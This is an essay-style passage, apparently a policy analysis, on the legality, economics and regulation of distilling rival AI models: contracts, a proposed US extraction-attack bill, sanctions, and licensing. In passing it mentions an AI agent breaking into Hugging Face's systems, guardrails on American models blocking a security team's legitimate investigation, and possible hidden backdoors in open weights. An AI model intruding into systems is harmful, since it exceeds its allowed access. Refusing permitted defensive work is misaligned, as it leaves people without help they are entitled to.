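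Suppose a company collects a million answers from a closed provider through its own paid account and trains a rival assistant on them. It has breached its contract unless the provider approved the project, though the amount it owes is unsettled for the reasons already given. A copyright claim would have little chance in the United States. Trade-secret and CFAA claims would also be weak, because the company didn't lie about its identity and had permission to log in. If the provider closes the account and the company opens another under a false name, the company would face claims for unauthorised access and a stronger trade-secret claim over whatever it collected afterwards.

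The third company has no OpenAI account and downloads a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. It has broken no promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI probably has no copyright in the answers. But the conversations also contain prompts, which their writers may own, and posting a conversation online doesn't necessarily give others permission to train on it. Whether training on such prompts is fair use remains unsettled. The dataset's licence may also restrict its use. Alpaca's developers, for example, released their training examples for non-commercial use only. If nobody owns the answers, such a condition may bind only people who agreed to it.

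This third company is legally safer than the second, though it may train on the same kind of text and produce an equally close imitation. Under current US law, a developer's legal risk depends mainly on how it got the outputs, and hardly at all on how much its model inherits from them.

### Government measures aimed at distillation

The US government has so far done more to condemn distillation by foreign companies than to penalise it. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House science office published a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026, signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios. The Center for Data Innovation says it designates foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. A memorandum can direct federal agencies, but it can't create a new offence or give Anthropic a new right to sue.

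The most developed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. The bill would have the government identify foreign companies that use "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the government would publish a list of attackers and could sanction them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies.

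As introduced, the bill defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the person asking the questions does any one of these things:

1. gets round technical, contractual or geographic limits on access;
2. uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
3. breaks terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

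The third condition does not require deception, so a Paris startup that trained a competing model through a paid account in its own name would meet it. The startup would also be an "entity of concern", which the bill defines to include any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack, not just those from China or Russia. An American startup that did the same would fall outside the definition. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly and relies too heavily on terms of service. Providers write those terms, so OpenAI could change what counts as an attack by revising its own.

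The bill would also make the purpose of the queries easier to establish. Officials could infer it from the queries' volume and pattern, their concentration on particular abilities, their timing relative to another model's development, or the use of coordinated accounts. Providers already have this kind of evidence, but it is weak proof of training, so the government could punish a company that used Claude heavily for some other purpose. The bill exempts training that follows the provider's terms or has the provider's authorisation.

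IAPS suggests that officials also consider an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions against foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The government wouldn't have to win a lawsuit first, but it would still have to treat querying a commercial service as theft of a trade secret, which is also the weak point in the private claim.

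The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 increased the pressure to act. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build the model. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that the question of who owns the data in AI systems was itself fraught. By 27 July, the state-run China Daily had responded to the possibility of sanctions in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

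By mid-October, the government had not imposed the sanctions. Zhou reported then that it had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice. Later that month, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report still recommended that the government penalize illicit extraction.

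Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop it from distilling or from building capable models. Zhipu, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation, has been on the list since January 2025 for unrelated reasons. Even so, according to the House report, NIST considers its newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars listed companies from using its services, but a company already using false accounts to get around one ban probably won't obey another.

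## Whether distilling competitors' models should be allowed

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to ban distillation itself. The three US agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 also recognised it as a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Anthropic calls it legitimate too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has called the legitimate use of distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

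The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried in February to distinguish authorised distillation from "adversarial" distillation. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) counts distillation as authorised when a company copies its own model, or an open model with a permissive licence. It describes adversarial distillation as often covert and often in breach of the provider's terms.

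A company that pays for access under its own name and trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms, but it hasn't lied about who it is. Few people defend using false accounts, so most of the disagreement is about whether a provider should be able to stop honest customers from training on the answers they buy.

### Who pays for the research

The commercial case for restricting distillation is that leading models are expensive to develop, and their developers have little time to recover the cost. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover a significant part of it in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government delays in releasing models, but an early distilled copy would also reduce what developers earn in those months.

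Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a cheap rival matches it. It breaks even after six months. If distillation lets the rival catch up in five months instead of eight, the developer loses $500 million instead of making $1 billion. If the rival catches up in nine months instead of twelve, the developer still makes $1.5 billion. These figures are invented, but any version of the argument depends on how many months distillation saves, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

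The technology writer Ben Thompson thinks the leading AI developers will be fine. His July 2026 Stratechery article, *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, treats AI as a market in which buyers don't care whose model produced a correct answer, so every supplier charges the same price and the one with the lowest running costs earns the most. In his example, three suppliers can make 10 units each, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. The first supplier makes a profit of $100, the second $50 and the third nothing. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have the lowest costs because they spend months making each level of ability cheaper to run before anyone else reaches it.

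But the $100 also has to pay for research. If the cheapest supplier spent $120 on research and the next-cheapest spent $20 because it copied, the cheapest supplier loses $20 and the copier makes $30. Thompson answers that sales will grow faster than training costs. That may be right, but it is a forecast, and the incentive argument depends on it.

David Rosenthal argues in DSHR's Blog (2026) that distillation is affordable only because providers subsidise their services so heavily. Thompson, by contrast, believes a chip shortage lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they otherwise could. Either way, raising prices is a poor defence against distillation. In the earlier illustration, a large RL job cost about 93 times as much as a million traces, so a provider would have to raise its prices about 93-fold to remove the saving, and would lose its ordinary customers long before that.

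Anthropic has an obvious stake in the incentive argument, but people who like open models have reason to take it seriously too. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the accusations are true, those models depend largely on the closed developers' spending. Sokhansanj replies that the closed developers relied in the same way on open-source software, published research and their users' data. That is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it leaves open who would pay to develop the next model to distill from.

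### Chips and competition with China

Anthropic also objects that distillation undercuts export controls, because a Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from chips it could not have bought. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which it sees as another reason to restrict them.

That last step is weak for plain SFT, because training on a set of answers takes little computing power. A Chinese developer needs far more for pre-training and RL, so export controls still hold it back when it distils, though less than they would if it didn't.

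According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios has suggested that abilities gained by distilling competitors' models may not hold up as detection improves. Investor Kevin Xu, quoted in Interconnects, argues that companies addicted to distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off could help them in the long run.

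Xu applies Microsoft's argument about models to whole companies. Experiments on models don't support it, since a model NVIDIA distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat R1 on several tests after RL. Engineers may differ from models, because a team that never has to build its own RL tasks may not learn how to. But DeepSeek had already trained a very large model with RL and no example traces, so at least one of the accused companies knew how to train a model without a teacher.

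### Dangerous abilities

The security argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's profits, is that copying spreads dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of advanced coding, which a student model may learn with little or none of the safety training. According to the Washington Examiner, the White House memorandum of April 2026 alleges that foreign developers can deliberately strip out protections.

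Whether a student model inherits its teacher's safeguards depends largely on what the student's developer chooses to copy, but this hardly matters for open-weight students. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove such a model's protections easily. Once they are removed, a model that learned hacking from its own RL is as dangerous as one that learned it from Claude. A government worried about this should regulate the release of models with dangerous abilities, whether or not those abilities were distilled.

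Distillation could still matter by making those abilities available sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, Hedlin reports. According to IAPS, the British government thinks the leading models' capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind has half the leader's ability, and one seven months behind has about 30%. If stopping distillation added two months to the lag, those figures would fall to about 35% and 21%. Defenders would gain two useful months to repair their software, but the open models would still reach the same abilities.

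The two-month figure is an assumption. Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to measure how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities and whether a developer could get the same gain from open-weight models already available. If so, blocking access to closed teacher models would achieve little.

Restricting open models also has a security drawback. Thompson recounts that after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the guardrails on American models stopped the company's security team from using them to investigate. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. One incident isn't enough to show that open models help defenders more than attackers, and a good enough American open model would have worked as well, had one existed.

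A company can consistently support open models and object to others copying its closed ones. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of free-riding, but it also signed a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both kinds of model, signed it too.

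### The comparison with training on public writing

Thompson asks whom a distiller wrongs, given that the leading developers built their models by scraping the open internet. Vincent also sees a tension between arguing for free training on other people's work and restricting the use of one's own outputs. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post from the law blog IPKat, includes a picture of a cat that has reported another cat for fishing from the same pier.

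Whether a developer distills a competitor's model or trains on web text, it uses text without asking whoever produced it, often with the same loss function, and the resulting model may compete with the source. Distillation is easier to defend on payment, because the distiller buys the answers, while most web authors are paid nothing.

The clearest difference between distilling a model and crawling the web is that a customer accepts the provider's terms before using the model, while a crawler usually collects pages without agreeing to anything. *Distilling the arguments down* observes that providers rely on contract rather than intellectual property law. Breaking a promise is wrong in itself. But people get such promises partly because they are in a position to demand them, and someone who posts essays on a public website can't make every visitor sign an agreement.

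Distillation also differs in purpose from training on web pages, though the difference is smaller for some sites. A developer that trains a student model on Claude's solutions to coding problems wants the student to solve such problems in Claude's place. A developer that trains a chatbot on a hiking blog isn't trying to replace the blog, even if readers stop visiting once the chatbot can plan their walks. News sites and programming forums are closer to Claude's position, because chatbots answer the same questions they do.

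The harm from distillation is also easier to trace than the harm to writers whose work is used in pre-training. A 100,000-word novel comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, about four billionths of the 30 trillion that Microsoft used in pre-training, and no test could detect its absence. One teacher, by contrast, can supply all of a student's SFT examples. A provider can therefore point to a particular competitor that took a specific share of its skill, while writers are harmed by the use of all their works together and can seldom prove individual harm. The total harm to writers could still be larger.

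The comparison with training on writers' work is a good reason to call some providers inconsistent, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. If developers wronged writers, letting a startup copy Claude doesn't compensate them. Inconsistency is also a weak answer to a provider's complaint about fake accounts, unless that provider's own crawler got around blocks in a similar way.

A provider could be consistent by paying for its training text and charging others to train on its outputs. Thompson would rather make both free. He wants a US law that makes collecting training data fair use and bars terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Providers would give up their bans on distillation in return for protection from copyright suits. Everyone would get cheaper AI, including writers, who would give up their copyright claims.

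### Taking apart a rival's product

Reverse engineering is a better precedent for distillation in some ways. A carmaker can buy a competitor's car, take it apart and use what it learns, and most people consider this ordinary competition. A distiller also pays the market price and studies the product from outside, and it needs its own base model much as the carmaker needs its own factory.

But the carmaker's engineers have to work out what a part does and how to make it. That takes time, during which the original maker keeps its lead, and patents may protect the part afterwards. A student model can learn a skill directly from examples, perhaps without its developer understanding the skill. Sokhansanj considers patents a poor fit for distillation, because copying a model's behaviour doesn't by itself copy a patented method. So if copying is very fast, the case for allowing reverse engineering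 is weaker for distillation, for the reason the six-month example gives. Providers already slow copying by hiding their models' reasoning traces.

### Who a ban would stop

Nathan Lambert, who has distilled from closed models, worries that restrictions would mostly hurt academics and small companies. Providers have rarely enforced their bans on training on model outputs. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts. He doubts that Congress would ban open-weight models outright, but a vague law could make it risky to build on Chinese ones, and a small team can't afford to go to court to learn whether its work is legal.

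Many people would be affected. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert thinks American replacements would take at least six months to build and win users, by which time many researchers would have moved to closed platforms. He expects Chinese companies to keep copying regardless of American law, just as Chinese makers of image and video models have taken risks with copyrighted material that no American company would.

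This argument works against a broad ban, but a rule can be narrower. Lambert wants people to call the Chinese conduct jailbreaking or abuse, so that the conduct doesn't discredit distillation. Sokhansanj wants the government to pursue false accounts and attempts to get around access limits. He also suggests protecting providers from antitrust claims when they share warnings about suspicious customers, but giving them no new rights over their models' outputs.

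I expect such a rule would do the least damage if the estimates of distillation's effect turn out to be wrong, because it punishes deception regardless of how much the deceiver's model gained. It would still catch some innocent people. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every copying method it lists has harmless uses, and a researcher who has Claude grade ten thousand essays looks a lot like a distiller. Honest customers would also still be bound by whatever terms the provider writes.

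### Licensed access to a teacher

A provider could instead sell those customers the right to train on its models' outputs. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, outlines a version of this for companies in the United States and allied countries. It argues that American startups now get the capabilities of American models indirectly, through Chinese open-weight models that allegedly copied them. For example, Thinking Machines began supervised fine-tuning of its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was lawful, but using GPT or Claude in the same way was forbidden.

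Under the proposal, buyers could release their students openly or keep them private, with these limits on access:

- The teacher would trail the provider's newest model.
- The licence would cover defined abilities, and could leave out the most sensitive biological and cyber ones.
- Only verified companies could buy it.
- The provider would meter and audit its use.

Sequoia leaves the price, the length of the delay and the choice of buyers open for debate. It suggests that if providers don't offer licences voluntarily, the government could eventually require them to do so as a condition of major federal AI contracts. Sequoia profits by investing in startups, and cheap access to good teacher models would make many startups more valuable.

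Providers can already sell such licences without a new law. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow training on Claude's outputs with its approval. If these licences are as rare as Sequoia suggests, providers probably expect to lose more from selling them than buyers would pay.

A licence to distill can benefit both sides only if it saves the buyer more in research than the provider loses to the new competitor. Any fee between those two amounts then leaves both better off. Suppose the licence saves the buyer about $14 million, as in the earlier comparison with a large RL job. If competition from the student model would reduce the provider's profits by $5 million, both sides would gain from a fee of $9 million. If it would reduce them by $20 million, the provider would need a higher fee than the buyer could justify.

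Open-weight teachers make L smaller than it appears. If a startup would otherwise train on Kimi, a provider that refuses to sell will still face the competitor and will lose the fee. By selling, the provider would also learn who is training on its model and for what purpose, which it now has to guess from traffic. These are reasonable grounds to sell, particularly to a hospital or an engineering firm that would never have competed with it.

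The delay is harder to get right. A provider won't want to license its newest model during the few months when that model earns back most of its costs. But if open-weight models are four to seven months behind in other skills as well, a licence for a teacher model older than that offers little that a free model doesn't, so the period in which a licence is both available and useful could be very short.

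Buyers would also want reasoning traces, because Ren and colleagues' student model gained much less on code without them. A provider that hides its traces will be reluctant to sell them, especially if the buyer can release its student openly. Anyone could then train on the student's own traces, including companies that the provider had refused to supply, so checking buyers' identities would protect the provider only until the first open release.

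Leaving dangerous subjects out of a licence offers only limited protection. Traces from an arithmetic game improved Ren and colleagues' student model at code and science, so a licence limited to mathematics could still make a student better at hacking. A provider would have to test the finished student as well as the prompts. Metering is also limited, because it tracks how many tokens were sold but not how the buyer used them. A proper audit would require access to the buyer's training data, which few startups would want to show a competitor.

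Forcing providers to sell wouldn't solve these problems. If the government set the fee too low, providers would be in much the same position as under Thompson's law, and if it set the fee too high, nobody would buy. A reluctant provider could comply by offering an old model without traces. Under Thompson's law, it could similarly keep its best models for internal use.

### What the student's developer still depends on

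A developer licensed to distil a provider's model keeps its finished student model if the provider ends the contract, because the developer holds the parameters. But it needs the provider again if it wants a better student.

For a developer with no RL team, the licence fee is a bigger risk than the price of tokens. Even if token prices doubled, traces would cost far less than a large RL job. But once a provider knows that a customer has no RL team, it can charge almost as much for a licence as building a team would cost.

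The provider might also withdraw access, either because the customer has become a threat or because a government objects. Open-weight teachers are safer because nobody can take back a downloaded model, but their developers can stop publishing new ones. Stratechery reports that Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its leading models earlier in 2026 and then reversed that decision. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. Sequoia adds that users can't prove a model has no hidden backdoor just by having its weights, and it considers that risk unacceptable for defence and critical infrastructure.

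Changes to the teacher can be as disruptive as losing it. Wu and colleagues found that SFT and on-policy distillation need to use the same teacher, so a provider that retires a model midway could spoil a customer's training run. A new version might also have different dispositions, which the student could pick up without anyone noticing. Anthropic is developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. Licensed developers send much the same requests as illicit ones, so they would have to trust Anthropic to tell the two groups apart.

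A contract can fix the model version, the notice period and the fee for a few years. After that, the developer's bargaining position depends on what it could do without the provider. The developer's own prompts, graders and RL tasks are worth paying for even while it has a good teacher model, because it can use them with a different teacher or without one.
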